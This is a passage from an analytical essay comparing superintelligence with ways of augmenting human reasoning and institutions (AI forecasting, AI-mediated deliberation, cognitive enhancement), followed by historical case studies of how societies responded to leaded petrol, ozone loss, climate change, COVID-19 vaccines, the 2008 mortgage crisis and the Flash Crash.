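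Engelbart described an architect working at a screen three feet wide with a pointer and a small keyboard. As the architect shapes a building on a hillside, the computer works out that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect still designs the building but no longer calculates the angles. He proposed to start with tools for computer programmers, since each gain in their effectiveness would help them produce the next. The proposal resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that people remain part of the system that improves.

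Much of what he imagined is now ordinary office equipment, but the worry he began with remains sixty years later, perhaps partly because better tools create work as well as save it. Programmers with good tools write far more software, and other people then have to find and patch its flaws. Augmentation hasn't necessarily failed, since people might be coping much worse without computers. But a tool, or a superintelligence, that speeds up invention and the response to it equally leaves the gap between them unchanged.

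### Surgery or nothing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

A commenter on an online forum called the framing "a terribly false dichotomy" because it seemed to offer only a choice between building a superintelligence that can solve almost anything and having no hope of becoming wiser, more capable or better coordinated. The commenter thought people could get very large benefits from technology, including AI, without giving any system the autonomy and generality of a superintelligence, and that each gain in wisdom would also make them less likely to take a badly judged gamble.

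The objection may be unfair to Bostrom. The commenter admitted to having read only parts of the paper, and another reader, answering a similar complaint, pointed out that Bostrom does consider ways of extending life without superintelligence. But it is a sound objection to Good's argument, because people should want to know about the alternatives before agreeing to build superintelligence.

The commenter recommended Oliver Sourbut's *AI for human reasoning for rationalists* for more detail. The Future of Life Institute Podcast introduces Sourbut as a researcher at the Future of Life Foundation. He wants a middle way between teaching people good habits of thought one at a time and remaking their brains. He suggests first asking which kinds of human reasoning are working poorly, from noticing a problem to acting on it together, and only then asking what software might help.

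### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

Organisation is the oldest way to get more thinking out of the same brains. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, and never exists in a single mind. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are sailing half empty. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of firms use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

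A price is about the smallest message one could send, so people who can take in very little can still use it. But it reflects only the costs that buyers and sellers have to bear. If a factory poisons a river and no law makes it pay for the damage, its goods stay cheap. Many harms of new technology are like this, and Hayek's price mechanism works for them only after somebody has noticed the harm and a legislature has put a charge on it.

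The anthropologist Joseph Henrich applied a similar idea to invention in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). People copy one another accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises Henrich as concluding that the collective brain, rather than the individual mind, is the unit of adaptive intelligence.

Henrich illustrates this with two imaginary peoples. One in ten Geniuses works out a certain invention alone in a lifetime, but each Genius has only one friend to learn from. Only one in a thousand Butterflies works it out, but each has ten friends. Anyone who tries to learn the invention from a friend who has it succeeds half the time. If $a$ is the chance of inventing it alone and $k$ is the number of friends, the share $p$ of people who end up with it settles where

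$$p = 1-(1-a)\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)^k$$

A person lacks an invention only if they neither invent it themselves nor learn it from any friend. Henrich's two cases are the Geniuses, who have one friend each, and the Butterflies, who have ten. The same formula gives the other cases.

| Friends each person can learn from | Geniuses who have the invention | Butterflies who have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.2% |
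| 2 | 48% | 6% |
| 3 | 81% | 76% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The jump between two friends and three occurs because inventors with more than two friends pass the invention on to more than one other person on average, as does everyone who learns it from them. Past that point, being a hundred times more inventive makes hardly any difference.

The model assumes that some Butterfly will eventually have the idea. If an invention is beyond all of them, friends don't help, and that is the case a defender of superintelligence has in mind. The model also assumes that people can recognise a good idea when a friend shows it to them, though a false rumour would spread between friends just as well.

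Experiments on small groups suggest that the second assumption matters a lot. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil gave students a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9 percent of those working alone solved it, but about three-quarters of the groups did. A student who has the answer can usually show the others why it is right.

Groups do much worse when each member holds a different piece of the answer. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies in which researchers divided clues among the members of a group, who then had to choose the best option, such as a job candidate. These groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had every clue. They spent most of their time on the clues everyone already knew. Regulating a pesticide is often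 more like this than like the card puzzle, since the toxicologist, the beekeeper and the lawyer each know something the others don't. Atreides had a point that specialists lose a lot in explaining things to one another.

Institutions partly make up for this by forcing people to share what they know, as when a court hears witnesses in turn or an agency has to answer every comment. Bakshi, who works at a law firm, notes that over centuries law has developed ways to reason about ambiguous cases and coordinate people with incompatible goals. He argues that even what we call a single intelligence depends on institutions, incentives and knowledge handed down by others. His conclusion that larger models alone can't produce general intelligence is harder to accept, because language models learn from the written record those institutions left and can now solve important open problems in mathematics.

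### The ceiling on a hierarchy

The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam has a more formal argument about which kinds of organisation can handle complicated problems. In *Complexity rising* (2002), he measures the complexity of a group's behaviour by counting the independent things it does at a given scale. A Roman legion's behaviour was large in scale but simple, because thousands of soldiers did the same thing. People milling about in a crowd do many different things, but the effects cancel out. In a modern economy, many different activities fit together.

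In a strict hierarchy, the parts coordinate only through the person at the top. That person's own behaviour must reflect every way in which one part's actions depend on another's, so the coordinated behaviour of the whole can be no more complex than one person's. Middle managers help by summarising reports on the way up and adding detail to orders on the way down, but the person at the top can't coordinate details that the summaries leave out. This limit disappears where the parts deal with one another directly. The reasoning is close to Ashby's law, applied to the inside of an organisation.

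Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 departments and each has three problems a day that involve one other department. If the chief executive settles all 1,500 problems, at five minutes each, the work takes 125 hours a day. If the departments settle them directly, each department spends 15 minutes a day. Bar-Yam thinks planned economies ran into this limit in supplying food, and kept the task manageable by offering few products in few shops.

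He acknowledges that real organisations are never strict hierarchies, so the ceiling applies to an idealised case. The collapse of the Soviet bloc, which he gives as evidence, also had other causes. Some decisions can't be divided into conversations between pairs. If all 1,000 departments had to agree on one logo by talking two at a time, they would need 499,500 conversations, while a chief executive could just choose one. Networks are good at handling many local problems at once, but a ban on a dangerous technology is a single decision that has to cover everyone, so it needs something more like a centre.

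A defender of superintelligence can also argue that if the mind at the top sets the limit, putting a greater mind there would raise it. Bar-Yam briefly considers a computer program that would allocate a country's oil, but he doubts it would work, partly because the calculation is so hard and partly because getting the data in and out would often be impossible. Computers handle vastly more data than they did in 2002, which weakens this reply. It weakens Hayek's point less, because people often don't know how much oil they could do without until they see the price.

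### Forecasting by machine

Software can also help the people who stay in charge. Forecasting is a good way to test this because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened.

An AI superforecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that leads it through a long research process (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares such systems with human superforecasters. In July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the humans, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, looks for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI to rank above the median superforecast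 on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events and so demand more judgement.

*Not So Fast*, published by the superforecasters' own firm, Good Judgment, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the machines compared with them have kept improving. The firm sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. The institute had listed the same caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

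A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus gives people and bots the same questions in the same season. A typical question, from *FutureEval Spring Results*, asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the score of a team of the best bots against a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

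| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant, but the four best individual forecasters were still people. Adding members to a team does not always improve its forecasts, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten.

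Some professionals have changed their minds about whether language models can compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville wrote a year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they couldn't, and now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in saying so, but the scores support his view. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't forecast meaningfully better than trained people still stands, though the trend in the table points against it.

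AI forecasting would probably help people cope with technology mainly by making good forecasts available to those who never had them. A small ministry that can't hire ten professional forecasters could consult a machine of about the same skill, though it would still have to decide how much to trust the machine. *Programming Prescience* (2026) cites earlier research in which people forecasting with AI did at least as well as people without it, but it also describes why users find tests of AI forecasters hard to rely on. When a model is tested on past events, its training data may include the outcomes, and a good test score may not carry over to the user's question. Most forecasting contest questions resolve within months, and neither people nor machines have much of a track record at predicting what a technology will do to a society over twenty years.

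### The Habermas Machine

Forecasts help with understanding, but agreement is often slower, even when people of good will try hard to reach it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how American doctors, patients and officials spent 20 years revising the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Medical practitioners and patient groups widely praised the result, but many technologies change completely in 20 years.

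In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested whether a machine could make deliberation quicker. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. The 5,734 British adults who took part mostly worked in groups of five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

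Each member first wrote a short private opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the leading drafts. The members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to write a revised version. A round took about 15 minutes.

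To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but members endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers allowed for length. In the main experiments, which had no human mediators, people preferred the revised statement to the first one in about two-thirds of cases.

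People's own views also moved closer together. Agreement, which Tessler and colleagues measured as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement didn't change in other groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of about 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones.

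The effect was smaller on issues where people already held firm views. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, but views on Brexit didn't change. The machine also doesn't check facts, so an ill-informed group can end up with a well-written but ill-informed statement. And participants only had to agree on a paragraph, without having to accept consequences such as higher water bills.

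Two lesser findings suggest that better mediation may depend more on good procedures and narrow tools than on much greater intelligence. In rounds that the human mediators won, opinions seem to have converged in a similar way, so the procedure may matter more than who runs it. The researchers also found evidence that their specially trained model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer general model that they had only given instructions. However, the human mediators were amateurs, and general models have improved greatly since.

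*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private, written mediation gives people no chance to get to know one another. That could matter a good deal for carrying out a response to technological change, because people who have met may be more willing to keep an inconvenient promise.

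### What no mediator can do

An AI mediator that keeps each side's information private might also help with bargaining. The states that share the Colorado River have reason to hide how little they would accept for their water, but each might tell a mediator it trusted to keep the figure secret.

Suppose a possible seller and a possible buyer each value the water at somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Each knows only their own value. Both report a value to the machine, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two reports. The seller gains by reporting a bit too much and the buyer by reporting a bit too little. If both shade their reports in the way that serves them best, they trade only when the water is worth at least 25 more to the buyer than to the seller. They miss 44 percent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the less valuable ones,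 so they still get 84 percent of the possible gain.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary scheme can beat this in such a case unless somebody else puts in money. The result applies equally to a superintelligent mediator and a simple program. A more intelligent mediator could get round it only by learning what the water is worth in some other way, for example from crop yields and satellite pictures, and a narrow tool might be able to do that too.

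Tools that help people coordinate can also help them collude, and Sourbut warns that such collusion could range from cartels to a small group that shuts most people out of power altogether. He therefore wants developers to prefer tools that favour good uses, and to think about who gets them. It isn't clear how to build a mediator that could help ten governments fight a disease without also being able to help ten companies fix a price.

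### Somebody still has to read it

The time people take to consider a tool's advice limits how much the tool can speed up their decisions. Suppose a minister's office spends 30 hours gathering and analysing evidence for a decision, then 10 hours reading the results, arguing and making up its mind. Software that did the first part instantly would cut the total from 40 hours to 10, making decisions four times faster. Further improvements to the software would not shorten the remaining 10 hours.

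This objection to augmentation, which defenders of superintelligence sometimes raise, applies equally to a superintelligent adviser. The office would need the same 10 hours to read and discuss its recommendations, and perhaps more if the reasoning was unfamiliar. A superintelligence avoids this limit only if people let it decide. Its advantage over good tools here therefore depends on people giving up control, so advocates who promise that people will stay in charge can't also claim that advantage.

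People may also get worse at judging advice once they rely on it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish clinics that had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have changed at the same time. If the effect is real, a tool can improve what people achieve with it while making them worse at working alone, including at noticing when the tool is wrong.

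Koon (2025), in *Creating "Full-Stack" Hybrid Reasoning Systems that Prioritize and Enhance Human Intelligence*, argues that developers focus on improving AI when the urgent need is for wiser and more intelligent human participation, which tools for critical thinking and expertise could support. Such tools might slow people down, since a program that makes its user think through an objection takes longer than one that supplies the answer. Companies that sell to busy offices therefore have little reason to build them.

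### Changing the brain itself

The remaining route is to improve the brain. Drugs are the quickest way to try, but their effects are modest and can have drawbacks. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017) gave stimulants to 39 players. Those on modafinil or methylphenidate seem to have played better, but they also thought for longer and lost more games on time. Over all the games, the drugs made no significant difference. Deeper but slower thought would only partly help people keep up with faster technology.

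Implants that link the brain to a computer already help some paralysed people to communicate. Zheng and Meister doubt that the implants would do much for a healthy person, and suggest that Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes them, could use a telephone instead. If thought runs at about 10 bits a second, a connection that can carry millions of bits a second would go almost entirely unused.

Genetic selection has clearer arithmetic behind it. Couples having fertility treatment often produce several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of each and add up many small genetic differences that go with higher intelligence-test scores, and the parents can then choose the embryo with the highest total. If the total predicts a share $R^2$ of the differences in test scores across the population, the expected gain over a random choice is roughly

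$$15 \times i_n \times \sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}$$

Here 15 points is the usual spread of test scores (one standard deviation), and $i_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws usually stands above the average, which is about 1.54 standard deviations for ten draws. The formula divides by two because the genetic variance between siblings is about half that between strangers. With ten embryos, the gain is 3.6 points if the genetic score predicts 5 percent of the differences in test scores, 6.3 if it predicts 15 percent, and 11.5 if it predicts 50 percent.

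Carl Shulman and Bostrom reached the last figure in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) by assuming far better genetic knowledge than anyone had then. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) put the realistic gain at about 2.5 IQ points with the polygenic scores available at the time. An extra year of school has a similar effect, adding an estimated 1 to 5 points according to *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018).

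Small average gains can still matter at the top. If a whole generation gained 5 IQ points, the number scoring above 145 would nearly triple, from about 1,350 per million to about 3,800. But most parents don't use fertility treatment, and children take a long time to grow up. By the end of the twentieth century, Jones's innovators were about 31 when they began to produce major ideas. Someone whose parents chose an embryo in 2027 would reach that age in 2058.

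More radical proposals would give larger gains or come sooner, but nobody has shown that they work in people. Shulman and Bostrom considered growing eggs and sperm from embryos' stem cells, so that a laboratory could run several generations of selection before anyone was born. They estimated that five rounds could add as many as 65 IQ points. Researchers have made working eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (GeneSmith and kman, 2023) proposes editing many genes in the brains of living adults, which would remove the wait for children to grow up. The method would require safely delivering hundreds of edits to a large share of the brain's cells, and many of those genes may act while the brain is forming, too early for an adult to benefit.

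Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour human enhancement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that researchers must make a superintelligence safe on the first attempt, and that today's researchers aren't up to it because they too easily convince themselves that a plan will work. Much more intelligent people might see why a plan would fail before anyone tried it. They would also start with human feelings and motives, which nobody knows how to give reliably to a machine.

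Yudkowsky and Soares accept more of Good's argument than most of its critics do. They agree that a shortage of intelligence is a binding constraint on at least one problem, the safe construction of a superintelligence, so they don't want present-day people to build one. Nobody knows whether an extra 20 or 30 IQ points would be enough, because there is no such population to study. As Persson and Savulescu warn, cleverer people with the same motives could also do more harm. Timing is the hardest problem. Sourbut doubts that radical enhancement will arrive soon enough, and Yudkowsky and Soares would probably agree unless governments first halt the race to build superintelligence.

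### Superintelligence under another name

AI tools are the quickest of these routes, but whether they avoid superintelligence depends on how the term is defined. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom included a collective form, a system of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists now. A society whose members all had excellent AI forecasters, mediators and researchers to help them might qualify. The commenter who complained of a false dichotomy conceded this but found the label confusing.

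A forecasting bot isn't a superintelligence by the usual definition, because forecasting is only one field. But most AI forecasters are general models with some added software, and much of their recent progress comes from the models. A company that wants a better forecaster therefore has a reason to want a better general model, which will also be better at writing code, persuading people and designing the next model. People could end up with a superintelligence this way without choosing to build one. The Habermas Machine is a counterexample, because its makers got good results by training an old, small model for a single job.

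The important difference in practice may be whether people can still reject a system's advice. An official who dislikes a forecast can ask a rival system, consult a colleague or ignore it, and the ministry will keep working. That becomes harder as the tools do more of the work and fewer people remember how to do it. The commenter also worried that AI might put the means of destruction into so many hands that only a single dominant superintelligence could keep them in check. Better forecasts and fairer meetings would do little to protect against that, although a government that used them well might restrict the dangerous materials sooner.

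## What held up the response to past technologies

If people usually fail to cope with a technology because they don't understand it, they should respond soon after somebody works out the danger. If the obstacle is institutions, coordination or will, they should know about the danger for years before they do much about it. One way to check is to date when people in past cases understood the problem, agreed on a response and carried it out.

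The table does this for seven cases. Several of the dates are debatable, and the leaded petrol case supports one side or the other depending on which date is used.

| Case | Danger understood | Response agreed | Response carried out | Where most of the delay fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1924 for factory workers, 1970s for children | 1970s and 1980s in rich countries | 1986 (Japan) to 2021 (Algeria) | Depends on the starting date |
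| Ozone loss | 1974 as a hypothesis | 1987 | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere | Agreement in rich countries, carrying out elsewhere |
| Carbon dioxide | 1979 | 1997, and again in 2015 | Not yet | Agreement and carrying out |
| COVID-19 vaccines | January 2020 | December 2020 | 2021 in rich countries, later elsewhere | Testing, then delivery |
| Mortgage securities | 2007 | 2008 to 2010 | 2008 onwards | Understanding |
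| Flash Crash | September 2010, partly disputed since | June 2010 | June 2010 | Understanding |
| PHP flaws | August 2026, with first signs in 2024 | Autumn 2026 | From October 21, 2026, still incomplete | Understanding and deciding, mixed together |

### Lead in petrol

General Motors chemists discovered in 1921 that a lead compound improved engine performance, according to Chemistry World. Three years later, dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery fell ill, and five died after convulsions. At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. A committee then examined a few hundred drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research.

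As Henderson predicted, almost all petrol contained lead by the 1970s. Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986, and Algeria became the last, in 2021, according to Our World in Data.

Critics of the case for superintelligence can count 97 years from the first deaths from leaded petrol, in 1924, to its last sale, in 2021, but much of that time may have been spent understanding the danger. In 1924 people knew only that concentrated lead killed factory workers. Good evidence that small amounts harmed children who seemed healthy came much later, above all in 1979, when the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman compared children's test scores with the lead in their milk teeth. If people first understood the danger in 1979, they took 55 years to understand it and another 42 to finish responding.

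The American response began before Needleman's study. From 1975, most new American cars had catalytic converters to reduce smog. Lead ruins these converters, so filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol. A rule meant to reduce smog was therefore partly responsible for getting lead out of the air.

The last twenty years fit the critics' account much better. When the United Nations started a programme to end the use of leaded petrol in 2002, most of the largest economies had already stopped using it, and no new discoveries were needed. Nearly every country in sub-Saharan Africa still used it then, but the region had switched to unleaded by 2006. A few countries elsewhere took until 2021. More capable toxicologists would have made little difference to Innospec's sales in Iraq and Indonesia. Innospec, the last large maker of the additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to paying bribes connected with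 those sales.

### Ozone and carbon dioxide

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs, gases used in aerosol cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but countries did not agree on a binding international limit until 1987. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors, so in this case people do seem to have had more data than they could attend to.

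Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The decisive evidence came together over the following months. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

In 1979 an American scientific panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The central estimate is still about 3°C. Governments agreed on emission limits for rich countries in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and adopted a looser global agreement in Paris in 2015, but the world's emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990.

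The economist Scott Barrett, who compared the two treaties in *Montreal v. Kyoto* (1999), argues that the difference lay in the incentives. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so each country that joined made staying out more costly for the rest. From 1990 a fund also paid poorer countries for the extra cost of giving up CFCs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Kyoto had nothing comparable. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2010), Barrett says that the approach of binding national totals "lacks credible enforcement mechanisms."

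In *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett, 1998), Barrett calculated that the total benefits of Kyoto's cuts should exceed the costs if countries made them as cheaply as possible. He doubted that the treaty would deliver the cuts, but he did not blame this on their being a bad deal for the world. The failure fits the familiar pattern of free-riding, in which countries benefit from others' cuts without making their own.

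The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions would be hard to copy for carbon dioxide. CFCs went into a limited range of products, whereas making almost anything releases some carbon dioxide. Countries that refused to trade with those outside a climate treaty would hurt themselves badly, so the outsiders might not believe the threat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, accepts that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He suggests splitting the problem into linked agreements on individual gases and sectors. Governments did this in 2016 for HFCs, a family of greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, by adding them to the Montreal Protocol.

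The legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts more weight on each country's own costs and benefits. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that these explain why the United States adopted one treaty so easily and rejected the other. The American estimates from the time are certainly lopsided:

| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
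| The same CFC cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

The CFC figures come from the Environmental Protection Agency in the 1980s and the Kyoto figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. By these estimates, the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country had, so it had no incentive to free-ride. Such estimates depend heavily on the value placed on lives and on the distant future. In a reply to Sunstein, Daniel Magraw criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable and said the comparison played down real differences between the two problems. But the gap between the figures for the two treaties is so wide that even a fairly large error would not close it.

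Barrett and Sunstein give the critics their best historical case. The same governments, with much the same advisers, acted quickly on ozone depletion and slowly on climate change, though scientists understood the two problems about equally well. A defender of superintelligence can reply that the cost of a response can fall. The price of solar power fell by almost 90 percent in the 2010s, mainly through research and mass production, and this has probably done more to cut emissions than most of the promises made at summits. Greater intelligence could have brought that price down sooner. It would have helped by making the response cheaper, since governments had understood the danger for decades.

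### Vaccines, trials and trust

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. By January 13, Moderna and American government scientists had settled on the design of a vaccine. They could work so fast because researchers had spent years studying related viruses. American regulators authorised the vaccine on December 18, 340 days after the design was settled.

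| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| From the design to the first dose in a volunteer | 63 |
| From the first dose to the start of the final trial | 133 |
| From the start of the final trial to its first result | 112 |
| From the first result to authorisation | 32 |

Part of the eleven months that followed the two days of scientific work was spent waiting for infections, which was not the institutions' fault. The final trial gave half of its 30,000 volunteers a placebo, and its organisers could not compare the two groups until enough people had caught the disease. At the first count, 90 people on the placebo had fallen ill and 5 on the vaccine. Thinking harder would not have made those infections happen sooner. Researchers could have saved time by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but whether to do that to healthy people, with no reliable treatment, is an ethical decision.

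A mind that could predict a vaccine's trial results from its design might not have needed the trial. But in January 2020 nobody could have known whether to trust such a prediction, and regulators would have been relying on it to approve injections for hundreds of millions of healthy people. Better biology might shorten testing considerably once its predictions have a record that regulators can check.

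Delivery was slower still in much of the world. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The vaccines existed, but rich countries had bought most of the early supply.

Governments also had to get people to change their behaviour, and a large study suggests that official readiness was a poor guide to how well this would go. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022, *The Lancet*) compared 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. It adjusted infection rates for conditions such as income, altitude and the seasons, then tested whether the remaining differences correlated with scores for pandemic preparedness, health care, government and trust.

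The preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infection rates, but trust did. The share of people who agreed that "most people can be trusted" accounted for 16.5 percent of the variation in infections, and trust in government accounted for 7.4 percent. If the link is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40 percent. Doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by about 13 percent.

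These results fit the view that people respond well when they expect others to do their part. They fit the institutional view less well than one might expect. Less corrupt countries did somewhat better, but measures of government effectiveness had no significant association with infections. Trust in science had no significant association with infections either.

The study can't show that trust caused the difference, because Bollyky and colleagues compared whole countries, tested each factor separately and left about 60 percent of the variation in infections unexplained. Trust was also unrelated to the share of infected people who died. The infection figures are model estimates, and countries differ in how well they count infections. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that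 better-prepared countries had more complete records, so a badly prepared country could look better than it was. Bollyky and colleagues corrected for under-reporting, but the accuracy of that correction depends on their model, including for Burundi, one of their examples of success without preparation.

Another limit of the preparedness scores is that they measure things like laboratories and plans, so their failure to predict infections is weak evidence about whether understanding the virus better would have helped.

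### Mortgage securities before 2008

The financial crisis is a much better example for the cognitive view. In the years before it, American banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the payments. They divided the claims into slices. The lower slices took the first losses, so the top slices could look very safe even when the loans were risky.

In *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009), Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford explain the trick with a pool of just two bonds. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if both default. If $p$ is the chance that one bond defaults and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two, the top slice fails with probability

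$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With no correlation this is 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.3 it is 3.7 percent, and if the bonds always default together it is 10 percent, so slicing has not reduced the risk at all. A small error in estimating how loans default together therefore causes a large error in estimating the risk of the safest-looking slice. Banks made the problem worse by pooling the middle slices of many deals and slicing the pools again.

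Raters and buyers badly underestimated how closely mortgage defaults in different states were correlated. They treated defaults in Florida and Nevada as largely separate events because American house prices had not fallen steeply nationwide since the 1930s. According to the 2011 report of the official inquiry into the crisis, the rating agency Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and 83 percent of those securities later lost it.

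The rating agencies had a reason to be generous, since the banks that issued the securities also paid for the ratings. But people who worked in mortgage securities seem to have believed in what they were selling. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong looked at what these people did with their own homes. If they had seen the crash coming, they should have sold or at least put off buying. On average they did no better than lawyers or than analysts who covered other industries, and some of them bought more housing as prices peaked.

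It isn't clear that foreseeing the damage from the US housing crash required a better brain. Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen report in a 2012 paper that analysts at Lehman Brothers had worked out in 2005 what would happen if house prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years. The analysts expected losses of about 17 percent on a typical pool of risky loans, which would have been disastrous, but gave this outcome only a 5 percent chance. A few investors looked at the same market, thought a fall much more likely and made fortunes when prices fell. People were able to understand the risk, but too few did, and those who did had more to gain by betting on a crash than by persuading a regulator to prevent one.

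### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of how the crash began. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to account for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as volume rose. The traders who normally bought and resold such contracts within the day never held more than about 6,000 between them.

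By 2:45:28 the standing orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 most prices were back to roughly where they had been.

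No committee could have understood the crash of May 6, 2010 in thirteen minutes, and understanding it afterwards took months. Crenshaw (2023), in *Statement Regarding the Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System*, recalls that regulators spent the first ten days collecting and analysing records of 19 billion traded shares. They published preliminary findings on May 18 and full findings on September 30, according to *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the CFTC, which regulates futures trading. Almost five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, of market manipulation that contributed to it. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing (placing orders one intends to cancel), according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

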